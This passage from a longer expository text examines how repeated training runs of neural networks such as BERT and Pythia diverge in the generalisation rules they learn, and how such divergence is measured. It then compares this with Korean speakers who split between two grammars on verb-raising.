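Many experimenters make five runs. If a rule arises in 10% of runs, the probability that it appears in none of the five is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 runs, the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n \le 0.05$. The requirement rises to 59 runs if the rule arises in 5% of runs, and to 299 if it arises in 1%.

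If the rule appears in none of $n$ runs, the same formula gives an upper bound on $p$. At 95% confidence, the bound is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is more than about 20. For smaller $n$, $3/n$ is too high, so the last column of the table gives the exact values.

| Runs | Chance of missing a rule that arises in 10% of runs | Chance of missing one that arises in 5% | Upper bound on $p$ if no run shows the rule |
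| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 26% |
| 25 | 7% | 28% | 11% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 3% |

None of the 100 BERT runs scored above 4% on the passives. We can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3% of runs fine-tuning the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, with the same procedure, would score higher. This bound applies only to such runs. Because all 100 started from the same pretrained model, the experiment sampled only one pretraining seed, and at the same confidence level the bound on the share of seeds that would give a higher score is 95%.

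A hundred runs can still miss rare outcomes. In the 2018 experiment on question formation, one LSTM with attention almost always moved the main auxiliary, while most of the others moved the first one. If an average of one run in a hundred produces such a network, another hundred runs would have a 37% chance of producing none. *BERTs of a feather* mentions a much larger experiment, in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining known operations in new ways. Most failed, and five or ten runs could easily have missed the small number that generalised well.

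These numbers are only for finding out whether a rule appears at all. Estimating how often it appears takes more runs. If 12 of 25 runs learn it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The formula also assumes there is a separating test that would reveal the rule.

### Published sets of repeated pretraining runs

Few researchers can afford 29 pretraining runs. Each of Sellam and colleagues' BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, even though BERT is small by today's standards. They released all 25 models so that others could repeat a fine-tuning experiment across pretraining seeds without paying for the pretraining. In the same year, the Mistral project at Stanford released ten runs, in two sizes, of GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI.

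*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed set of repeated runs for models that generate text. It extends Pythia, a family of openly released language models, to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run covers about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the release includes 154 snapshots of every run. The seed changes both the initial weights and how the software cuts the text into training sequences, so the runs learn from the same documents but not identical sequences.

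Average accuracy was similar across seeds at each size, and the runs went through the same phases of learning at about the same time, but their individual answers were less alike. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs ended about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. It had been higher early in training, around step 1,000 of 143,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this was because all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answers.

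Two of the ten largest models, seeds 3 and 4, had jumps in their loss during training, and their accuracy fell well below that of the others. This didn't happen to any of the 40 smaller models. Someone who had trained only seeds 5 to 9 at the largest size would have concluded that training at this size was stable. Statistics of the weights showed the two runs diverging before their scores dropped. But predicting a run's final score reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so the method wouldn't save much of the compute used by a bad run.

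These benchmarks are not separating tests, so the results, like those for the ImageNet networks, don't show which rules the runs learned. Other researchers have used the set to study narrower abilities. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model uses when processing the current one. Heads that attend to the previous word emerged at around step 1,000 in every seed, although their position in the network varied more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that some abilities appear abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, when a run learns the attention patterns the task requires. It builds on earlier evidence that scores on many tasks are bimodal across seeds and that larger models succeed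 more often.

Repeated runs are scarce for larger models. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the intermediate snapshots are not public. Recent papers typically include a few extra runs to check a main result. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares methods of cleaning web text, made five runs per method, but only for its smallest model size, 400 million weights, because of the cost. Every run with its own method beat every run with the rival method, so five runs per method were enough for that comparison.

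*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model with three billion weights benefits from training on artificial strings of brackets before any text. Three runs with different seeds were enough to establish a gain in average benchmark score, which was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. They were too few to establish the effect on a test of grammar, which ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A single run could have suggested either that the brackets help with grammar or that they hurt, and the stable average would not have revealed this variation.

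### Retraining only part of a model

Researchers can save compute by taking a finished model, replacing some of its layers with random weights and continuing training, instead of repeating the whole pretraining. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* does this with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. It resets the last attention layer and the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next word. Then it trains all the weights on a mixture of web text and exam questions, once for each seed.

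However, the copies are not fully independent, because they all inherit their lower layers from one pretraining run. They may agree on a separating test because those layers learned something by chance that another pretraining run would not have. The MultiBERTs results suggest that sharing a pretraining run makes models agree more.

Disagreement among the copies is better evidence that the training data leave the choice open, but the reset may cause some of it. The additional training in the Qwen experiment was too little to restore the original model's full score on the exam questions. Its copies were therefore relearning a damaged ability from little data, and chance may matter more in that situation than in ordinary pretraining. Researchers could check this by applying the same reset to the smaller Pythia models and comparing the resulting spread with that of the ten complete runs.

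## Measuring how far the runs agree

Suppose ten runs, all trained on the same ambiguous data, take a separating test of 100 yes/no items. A run that always follows one rule scores 100%, and a run that always follows the other scores 0%. The obvious summary is the mean score, but three very different sets of runs can have a mean of 50%:

| Ten runs | Mean score | Individual scores | Average agreement between two runs |
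| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five follow each rule | 50% | five at 100%, five at 0% | 44% |
| Every run guesses on every item | about 50% | mostly between 40% and 60% | about 50% |
| All give the same answers, half of them matching the first rule | 50% | all at 50% | 100% |

The last column is the share of items on which two runs give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs. When five runs follow each rule, 20 pairs agree on everything and 25 agree on nothing, so the average is 20/45, or 44%. With a hundred runs split evenly, it would be 49.5%, almost the same as the 50% expected from guessing. So neither the mean score nor the average agreement is enough to distinguish a training procedure that always produces one of two rules from one that produces no rule. A plot of the ten individual scores shows the difference clearly.

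But the plot can't distinguish runs that guess from runs that all give the same answers and match each listed rule about half the time, as they might if every run had learned a third, unlisted rule. The scores look nearly alike in both cases and only the agreement between runs differs, so an experimenter needs both the individual scores and the item-by-item agreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

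Two accurate runs often agree simply because both are usually right. If each gets 84% of the items right and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.84² = 70.6% of items and both are wrong on 0.16² = 2.6%. With two possible answers, they would therefore agree on 73.1% of items. With more than two, they would agree on fewer, because two wrong answers can differ.

The 100 BERT runs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* were about 84% accurate on held-out MNLI pairs, and two runs agreed on 93.1% of them on average. To express this relative to chance, let $A$ be the observed agreement and $C$ the agreement expected by chance:

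$$\frac{A - C}{1 - C} = \frac{0.931 - 0.731}{1 - 0.731} \approx 0.74$$

The BERT runs were thus about three quarters of the way from chance to complete agreement. (Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two judges, has the same form but works out $C$ from how often each judge uses each label.)

The 93.1% agreement also means that the runs shared most of their errors. Two runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the items, so one was right and the other wrong on at most 6.9%. Since each was wrong on about 16%, both must have been wrong on at least 12.5%. When one run was wrong, the other was also wrong at least 78% of the time, compared with 16% if the errors were independent. The hundred runs split exactly in half on only 8 of the 9,815 items. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that such items lie close to a boundary between labels that all the runs draw in roughly the same place.

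Correcting for chance can mislead when runs give the same answer to almost every item. On the HANS passives, every run answered "entailment" almost every time. Two runs that each did so on a random 99% of items would agree on about 98% by chance, so their kappa score would be close to zero even though a user could hardly tell the two models apart. Raw agreement is the better measure of whether two models behave alike, while corrected agreement shows whether they respond alike to differences between items.

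A correlation needs no separate baseline, because it averages zero when the runs' results are unrelated. Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, trained groups of networks on three visual tasks, such as recognising digits, changing only the initial weights within each group. The runs reached similar overall accuracy. The team then compared the runs' accuracy, confidence, response bias and reaction time image by image on new images. The average correlation between two runs ranged from 0.203 to 0.836 across these measures, so reporting only one of them may give a poor idea of how alike the runs are.

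### Scores that fall into two groups

Researchers call an ability of language models emergent if small models lack it and it appears abruptly at some larger size. Sceptics reply that many such jumps come from how the ability is scored. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues propose another explanation, that a model of a given size has some probability of learning the ability, and that this probability usually changes gradually with size. A graph with one run per size would then jump at the first size whose run happened to learn the ability. They tested this explanation by training as many as 250 runs of a single model size.

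In their main experiment, they trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The inputs included hints marking each digit's position, and the networks wrote the answer backwards, which makes carrying easier. They trained networks of each size with 200 different seeds. None of the smallest networks could handle the longer sums. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, the scores abruptly split into a high group and a low group. As the networks grew further, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the mean score both rose gradually. The most common score stayed low and then jumped, so someone training one run per size would probably have seen a sudden breakthrough.

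A second task, counting from one number to another, shows how a mean can mislead. The networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. As Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks, mean accuracy fell and then recovered, which made moderately wide networks look worse at counting. The share of runs scoring above 50% followed the same pattern, but accuracy among those runs improved steadily with width.

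For a larger model, they tested the partly reset copies of Qwen2.5 described earlier, with 80 seeds, on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights formed two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-weight model scored around 25% or higher. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, the copies near 0% had failed to produce a valid option. The two groups therefore differed mostly in whether they answered in the right format, rather than in which of two rules fitting the data they had learned.

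The question-formation experiment comes closer to such a choice, since all the training questions fitted both the hierarchical and the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 transformers of each size on a fixed mixture of questions and copying sentences. On the test that distinguished the two rules, the three-layer networks' scores mostly formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but they did not all apply the same one, so the disagreement between runs was clearer at the larger size.

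This pattern is what one should expect if scale changes the probability of learning a rule. Suppose a share $p$ of runs learns one rule perfectly and the rest learn its opposite. Two runs drawn at random then agree on the separating test with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Agreement is 82% when $p$ is 10%, falls to 50% when $p$ is 50%, and returns to 82% when $p$ is 90%. As models grow and $p$ rises, agreement falls before it rises. Agreement of 82% can also mean either that nearly all runs have learned the intended rule or that hardly any have.

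### Testing whether the two groups are real

Two humps in a histogram can arise by chance, especially with few runs, so Zhao and colleagues checked theirs with Hartigan's dip test. The test takes the cumulative distribution of the scores (for each value, the share of runs at or below it) and finds the single-peaked distribution closest to it. The "dip" is the largest gap between the two. If half the runs score exactly 0% and half exactly 100%, the dip is 0.25, the highest possible value. The $p$-value is the probability of a dip at least as large as the one observed if the scores came from a single-peaked distribution. For the smaller Qwen model with 10% exam questions, the $p$-value was below 0.001, and the split on question formation was also statistically significant. A significant dip doesn't show that there are exactly two groups, or what separates them.

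The scoring could also create the groups. An answer to a long sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a network gets each of 40 digits right 90% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, the figure is 67%. Small, continuous differences in skill could therefore put networks near opposite ends of the scale.

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a measure that has no threshold. For each test sequence $x$, they took the loss on the single worst-predicted token and averaged these values over the test set $X$:

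$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i L_i(x)$$

where $L_i(x)$ is the loss on the $i$-th token of $x$. They used the worst token because mistakes are rare, and an average over all tokens would hide them. The runs still fell into groups. On MMLU, the loss even revealed separate groups among low-scoring models that looked alike in accuracy. The ordinary language-modelling loss of the 80 runs, by contrast, formed one smooth hump, so a developer watching only the training curves would have had no hint of the split.

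### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so comparing only two runs' top choices discards most of this information. Suppose one run gives two words probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. Their top choices differ, although their predictions are almost identical. If the first run instead gave 90% and 10%, and the second gave 60% and 40%, they would share a top choice but their predictions would differ far more.

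The usual measure of such differences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two runs with next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ in the same context, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

where the sum covers every token $s$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.0008 for the runs at 51% and 49%, and about 0.23 for 90% against 60%. It is not symmetric, as swapping the 90% and 60% runs gives 0.31.

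Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, calculated the average KL divergence between runs of the PolyPythias models, using five of the ten seeds at each of the five sizes. They compared the runs on 4,662 tokens of ordinary text at many points in training, and found four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity of the runs | What the models have learned |
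| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to about 16 | hardly changes | almost nothing: every token gets nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | how common each token is, with little regard to context |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | to use the context, at first differently in each run |
| 2,000 onwards | rises slowly, mainly in larger models | to use patterns from earlier in the same text |

Every model's predictions kept improving, even while the runs grew apart. At step 256, the runs are alike because they all predict words roughly according to their overall frequencies. If one run then learns to predict verbs from context while another learns to predict nouns, both improve but their predictions diverge. High agreement early in training is therefore weak evidence of whether the runs will later learn the same rule.

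Size made the greatest difference in the last phase. The larger models converged again faster, while the smallest stopped converging and finished about as far apart as before training. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. At the largest size, the run with seed 3, one of five, was unstable, which if anything should have made the largest models look less alike. The last phase also begins around when models form induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincide.

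The overall average hides large differences between kinds of word. Runs came to agree closely on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended up further apart than before training. A similar pattern appeared when the models chose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The later phases also appeared in repeated pretraining runs of BERT. All these results come from ordinary English rather than a separating test, so they show where training on ordinary text does not settle the models' predictions, but not which rules the runs follow there.

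KL divergence also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so it works for repeated runs of one model but not directly for models from different developers. Correlating the models' scores avoids this restriction but can give misleading results. For example, two untrained models make nearly identical, uniform predictions, but the correlation between their scores is close to zero because the tiny deviations from uniform are random.

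### Walking from one run to another

Each of these measures compares what the runs produce. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared their weights. They took the 100 BERT runs, chose pairs, and mixed each pair's weights in varying proportions. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two runs, the mixtures

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

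lie on a straight line from one run to the other. Every point on the line is a complete set of weights for a working model, so Juneja and colleagues could calculate its loss on the held-out MNLI pairs. If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates the two runs. Its height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight-line average of the two ends:

$$\max_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B)\big)\big]$$

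If both runs have a loss of 0.4 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is 0.3 high. Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between runs by the highest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the convexity gap.

They first compared the five runs with the best scores on the HANS lexical-overlap pairs and the five with the worst. Runs within each group were well connected to one another, but barriers separated the two groups. Grouping all 100 runs by convexity gap then produced two clusters. Runs in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, so they accepted "The lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "The doctor visited the lawyer". Runs in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar and did better on the overlap pairs, but they were more likely to use the constituent shortcut, which accepts any complete grammatical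 unit of the first sentence as following from it. Neither cluster had learned the rule that the designers of HANS would consider correct.

A run's position relative to the two clusters correlated with its overlap score at 0.67, which accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores. An older candidate predictor, the sharpness of the loss around the final weights, had a correlation of only 0.24. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, the clusters again predicted behaviour on a separating test, with a correlation of 0.64. Longer training did not generally bring the clusters together on that task. Some runs near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in.

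The method is attractive because it needs only ordinary MNLI data to find the clusters. A developer who had never thought of lexical overlap could still discover that the runs were of two kinds, though the clusters wouldn't show how the two kinds differed in behaviour. The two kinds also differed somewhat in their ordinary MNLI scores, so the clusters are not linked only to behaviour on new kinds of input.

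Barriers can also separate runs that behave identically. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do −2 and −3. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 0, so the network always outputs 0. Reordering the units of a larger network can also create a barrier without changing its behaviour. This problem is less likely to affect the BERT runs because they all started from the same pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues searched for a reordering that would line up the runs better and found that the units already matched, although they could not rule out every possible reordering.

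Juneja and colleagues' result also conflicts with most work on image classifiers, where separately trained networks usually have no barrier between them once their units are aligned. They suggest one possible reason, which is that image classifiers can rely on local textures, whereas grammar involves the whole sentence. Until someone finds comparable clusters in more kinds of task, a low barrier is weak evidence that two runs have learned the same rule.

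### Similar internals

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that the network computes for that input at some layer. Many researchers compare networks by their representations, and some report that networks are becoming more alike. The best-known version of this claim comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that an ideal reality lies behind what we perceive.

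Huh and colleagues mainly measure similarity by comparing neighbours. For each input, they find the ten inputs with the closest representations in each network and calculate what share of the two lists is the same. The score is the average over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. The team also compared language models given Wikipedia captions with vision models given the matching pictures. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, which means the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. The team leaves open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with much left to explain.

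*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the reported trend came from how researchers measure similarity. Some popular measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. If each representation is a long list of numbers and there are few inputs, these measures give positive scores even to unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match well by chance. Larger models usually have longer representations and more layers, so their scores would rise even if the models were not converging.

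Gröger and colleagues correct for chance similarity by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recalculating the similarity, and repeating this many times. They set zero at a level that only, say, 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. When the reported score is the best match across all layers, they also use the best match across all layers in each shuffle.

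After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. With 1,024 picture–caption pairs, two unrelated networks would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours by chance, so 0.16 is well above chance but far from full agreement. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are near one another but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

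Other critics question the meaning of "the same representation". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that some measures ignore any reversible linear change to the numbers in a representation. Such measures normally can't tell two networks apart when each representation has at least as many numbers as there are inputs in the comparison, so convergence becomes almost trivial. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared representation of reality. Shuffling removes matches that arise by chance, but not those that arise from accidental regularities in the data both networks learned from.

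The evidence of similar internals can be stronger for repeated runs of one model. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four runs of a language model with three million weights. They measured how strongly each of its 16 attention heads affected the prediction of individual tokens, and used the results to map the tokens for each run. The maps had very similar overall shapes, with the same kinds of token, such as numbers or the ends of words, in the same regions. The four runs evidently produced models with much the same internal organisation.

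Two networks can have identical representations and still make different choices on new inputs. If they represent the coloured shapes identically, but the last layer uses colour in one and shape in the other, their score on the neighbour measure is a perfect 1 although they disagree about every red circle and blue square. Something like this is compatible with Huh and colleagues' argument, which covers only systems trained to do many tasks well. They accept that a system built for one purpose may find a shortcut that others do not share.

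The BERT runs show the same problem in real networks. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* compared runs that did relatively well on the overlap pairs with runs that failed on them. Its methods included CKA and stitching, which attaches the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests whether the combination still works. By both measures, the two groups differed mainly in the later layers. A comparison that reports only the best match between any two layers would probably pick early layers, where the runs are still much alike, and give a high score to two models that disagree on the overlap pairs.

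## Do human learners agree when their input is sparse?

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus depends on the assumption that children end up with the same grammar even when the sentences they hear allow several. Few people doubt that they do for the English question rule. But Korean children seem to hear almost no evidence about one rule of their language, and Korean speakers fall into two groups on that rule.

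### Why Korean word order hides the position of the verb

In French, the verb comes before an adverb like "souvent" ("often"), as in "Jean boit souvent du vin", literally "Jean drinks often wine". English has the opposite order, "John often drinks wine". Many linguists think the verb starts inside the verb phrase in both languages, but in French it moves to a higher position in the clause, to the left of the adverb. They call this movement verb-raising.

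A child learning French can detect verb-raising from word order. In Korean, the verb's original position and the higher position are both at the end of the sentence, so raising doesn't change the word order. Subtler tests have led some linguists to conclude that Korean has verb-raising and others that it doesn't. In 2007, Chung-hye Han, Jeffrey Lidz and Julien Musolino argued that all the data on both sides fit either analysis. If linguists looking for decisive evidence can't find it in these sentences, children probably can't either.

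Han, Lidz and Musolino found a possible clue in the meaning of negative sentences. "Cookie Monster didn't eat every cookie" can mean that he left at least one cookie or that he ate none. Linguists say that negation takes scope over the object on the "not every" reading, and that the object takes scope over negation on the "none" reading.

Three facts about Korean connect these readings to the position of the verb:

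- Scope follows position. In the usual word order, the Korean for "Someone criticized many people" can only be about one critic, whereas the English sentence also allows a different critic for each person.
- The object sits outside the verb phrase, because it has to come before adverbs such as "well".
- The word for "not" forms a unit with the verb, so it goes wherever the verb goes.

If the verb raises, "not" ends up above the object and the sentence means "not every". If the verb stays low, the object is above "not" and the sentence means "none".

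### The first experiment

In a truth-value judgement task, the participant watches an experimenter act out a story with toys, then decides whether a puppet's description of it is true. Only the scenario in which Cookie Monster eats two of three cookies distinguishes the two grammars. Speakers whose grammar raises the verb should accept "Cookie Monster didn't eat every cookie", and speakers whose grammar leaves it low should reject it. If he eats no cookies, both groups should accept the sentence, since someone who ate none also didn't eat all of them.

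The 2007 experiment had eight conditions with 20 adults in each, and every adult judged four test sentences. Korean has a short negation, placed before the verb, and a long one, placed after it and followed by a form of "do". Han, Lidz and Musolino tested both. They also tested sentences with "every" in the subject, such as "Every horse didn't jump over the fence". The subject is higher than the verb in either grammar, so these sentences should mean "none" for everyone. A later manuscript by the same three linguists, *Grammar Selection in the Absence of Evidence* (2013), gives the acceptance rates:

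| Sentence | Scenario where "none" is true | Scenario where only "not every" is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Every" in the object, short negation | 98% | 37% |
| "Every" in the object, long negation | 98% | 46% |
| "Every" in the subject, short negation | 100% | 4% |
| "Every" in the subject, long negation | 100% | 19% |

The low rates for subjects suggest that participants were not simply giving the puppet the benefit of the doubt. For objects, the averages were near 40%, but individuals accepted the "not every" reading almost always or almost never. If each speaker had accepted each sentence with 40% probability, about a third would have accepted exactly two of the four. Four-year-olds were divided in the same way.

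Han, Lidz and Musolino concluded that Korean speakers are split between two grammars and that each child picks one at random. If 40% of speakers have the raising grammar, two speakers chosen at random share a grammar 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from an even split.

### The same speakers a month later

Another possible explanation for the bimodal scores is that every speaker has both grammars, chooses one for the first sentence, and repeats that choice for the next three because it is fresh in mind. To test this, the team gave 31 adults 16 test sentences in March and retested 26 of those adults in April with new stories. Each adult judged sentences with both kinds of negation.

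Most participants gave the same pattern of answers to short and long negation. In March, ten of the 31 accepted one more sentence out of four with long negation than with short, and one did the reverse. A child who learned the two constructions separately, and guessed each time, would often get different results for them, so the consistency suggests that one underlying choice governs both.

Between March and April, average acceptance rose by 3 percentage points for short negation and fell by 1 for long, and neither change differed significantly from zero. Individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, but most participants' scores did not change at all. However, the standard error for short negation was 6 points with 26 people, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points, so some participants must have changed at least two of their four answers.

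Another result fits the theory less well. The adults in this experiment accepted the "not every" reading 73–81% of the time, compared with 37–46% in 2007. The manuscript attributes this to chance variation in who took part. If nearly everyone answered consistently, about 24 of the 31 adults accepted the reading. If the population were split evenly, a sample of 31 would include at least 24 such people only about once in 600 times. Chance is possible, but something about the participants or the procedure, such as testing the adults in classroom groups of four or five, may also have raised the rate.

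### Parents and children

If children pick a grammar at random, a child's grammar should be unrelated to the mother's. The team tested 22 children aged four to five and a half at a Korean preschool, and the mothers of 21 of them. Acceptance of the "not every" reading was between 38% and 48% for both generations and both kinds of negation, and individual scores again fell into two groups.

The mothers' answers did not predict their children's. The slope relating the two was −0.06 for short negation and −0.03 for long, where 1 would mean that a child's acceptance rate rises point for point with the mother's. A child's answers on long negation strongly predicted the same child's answers on short negation, with a slope of 0.92, so the task was reliable enough to reveal a strong relationship between mothers and children if there was one.

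With 21 pairs of mothers and children, the study could have missed a weaker correlation. For short negation, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. This rules out children reliably copying their mothers, but not mothers having some influence. The University of Maryland's *Parents can help, but children take a DIY approach to learning language* also describes the research as small in scale. It adds that geography or other social features predict most variation within a language, which makes the Korean case unusual. The case may not be unique, though. Han, Kim and colleagues' *Null Objects in Korean* builds on an earlier finding that Korean speakers differ over whether the pronoun "ku" ("he") can refer back to a phrase like "every boy".

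### What the random choice says about the learner

In *Endogenous sources of variation in language acquisition* (2016), Han, Musolino and Lidz argued that children's knowledge of verb position must be endogenous, meaning that it comes from inside the learner, because experience doesn't supply it.

In *Endogenous or exogenous?*, Piantadosi and Kidd reply that the data don't support this conclusion, because correlations are unreliable in such small samples. They add that in IQ research, a zero correlation between parents and children might count as strong evidence for influences other than genes, so it is odd to use one here as evidence for something internal. They also object that a child who picks an option at random cannot be showing built-in information about which option is right. They see better evidence for an internal contribution in children who systematically change their input, for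 instance by making an irregular language more regular.

They also doubt that the input contains no evidence on the point. Children hear siblings, other children and the media as well as their parents, and other parts of their grammar might make one option more likely. Differences in memory, motivation or attention could also affect both learning and test performance, so the cause of the split may not be linguistic.

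According to a reading group's blog post, *thoughts on han et al 2016 piantadosi* (2017), the original team maintained in a published reply that the results are evidence for linguistic knowledge internal to the child, and argued against memory, attention and general mental control as its source. The post suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they use "endogenous" differently. Piantadosi and Kidd take it to mean genetically specified, while the Korean team seems to mean anything the child brings to the task, including what it has already learned.

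Piantadosi and Kidd are right that a coin toss contains no information about which grammar is correct. But the child may still contribute the restriction to these two grammars and the tendency to keep only one. The consistency across both kinds of negation is evidence for this contribution, and would be even if mothers turned out to influence their children's choice, but it isn't evidence that the contribution is innate.

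The blog post also raises a problem that the month between sessions does not solve. Speakers might have no settled grammar until the first session forces them to choose. If they then remember that choice and repeat it in April, the experiment would have created the consistency it set out to measure. This explanation is harder to apply to a difference between samples, such as the high acceptance rate in the retested group, but retesting the same speakers cannot rule it out.

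It is also uncertain whether the two groups differ in the position of the verb. Kim (2017), in *An Experimental Study of Phonological Variation and Variation in Scope Judgments*, reproduced the split among adults and looked for a matching difference in pronunciation. In Korean, a consonant at the start of a word can become tense after certain other consonants. One theory of how grammar affects pronunciation implies that this should happen between the object and the verb only for speakers whose verb raises. Kim found no notable correlation between pronunciation and scope judgements. That theory may be wrong, since it cannot account for the large effect of how fast people speak. But Kim also questions whether "not" attaches to the verb as the two-grammar explanation requires. Speakers might still differ in their grammars, but in whether they can interpret the object in its original, lower position.

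### How ambiguous input can produce a split

Models of grammar learning differ in what the learner does with a sentence that several grammars allow. In some, the learner ignores it and waits for a sentence that only one of them allows. Gould (2015), in *Syntactic Learning from Ambiguous Evidence*, argues that such a learner has trouble with cases like Korean. Children may never hear a decisive sentence, and if decisive sentences guide all children to the same grammar, it is hard to see why they would choose different ones.

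Charles Yang's 2002 model, with which Gould compares his own, shows how a split can arise. Suppose a learner uses grammar A with probability $p$ and grammar B otherwise. Whenever the chosen grammar can analyse a sentence, the learner becomes slightly more likely to use it again. If both grammars can analyse every sentence, the new probability of using A is

$$p' = \begin{cases} p + \gamma(1-p) & \text{after using A} \\ (1-\gamma)\,p & \text{after using B} \end{cases}$$

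where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. The average of the new value is

$$p\,[\,p + \gamma(1-p)\,] + (1-p)(1-\gamma)\,p = p,$$

so the sentences push the learner in neither direction on average. However, each individual learner keeps moving until $p$ is close to 0 or 1, where it stays. Since the average across learners never changes, the share who end up with A equals the starting value of $p$. If all learners start at 0.5, half end up with each grammar, and every one of them is consistent. If they start at 0.95, nearly all of them end up with A, having heard the same uninformative sentences.

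The model also implies that young children use both grammars for a while. The four-year-olds were already divided, so testing this would require younger children, who may find the task too hard.

Gould's learner makes more use of ambiguous sentences. It represents a grammar as a set of choices, each with its own weights, which start out equal. It generates sentences from its current weights and gradually adjusts them to make the sentences in its input more probable. Because a sentence depends on several choices, the weights on one can affect how the learner adjusts another. A sentence that doesn't settle the position of the verb can therefore still change the weights for that choice.

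Gould (2017), in *Head-finality and verb movement in Korean*, simulated a simplified version of Korean, first with three such choices and then with five, and accounted for the variation between speakers in verb movement. The paper presents the model as a way to explain both variation and its absence. The simulations show that learners who use ambiguous evidence can diverge. They don't show that Korean children learn this way, but they do weaken the inference that learners who diverge are choosing at random, because the input may influence the choice even when no single sentence settles it.

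### A case where learners agree

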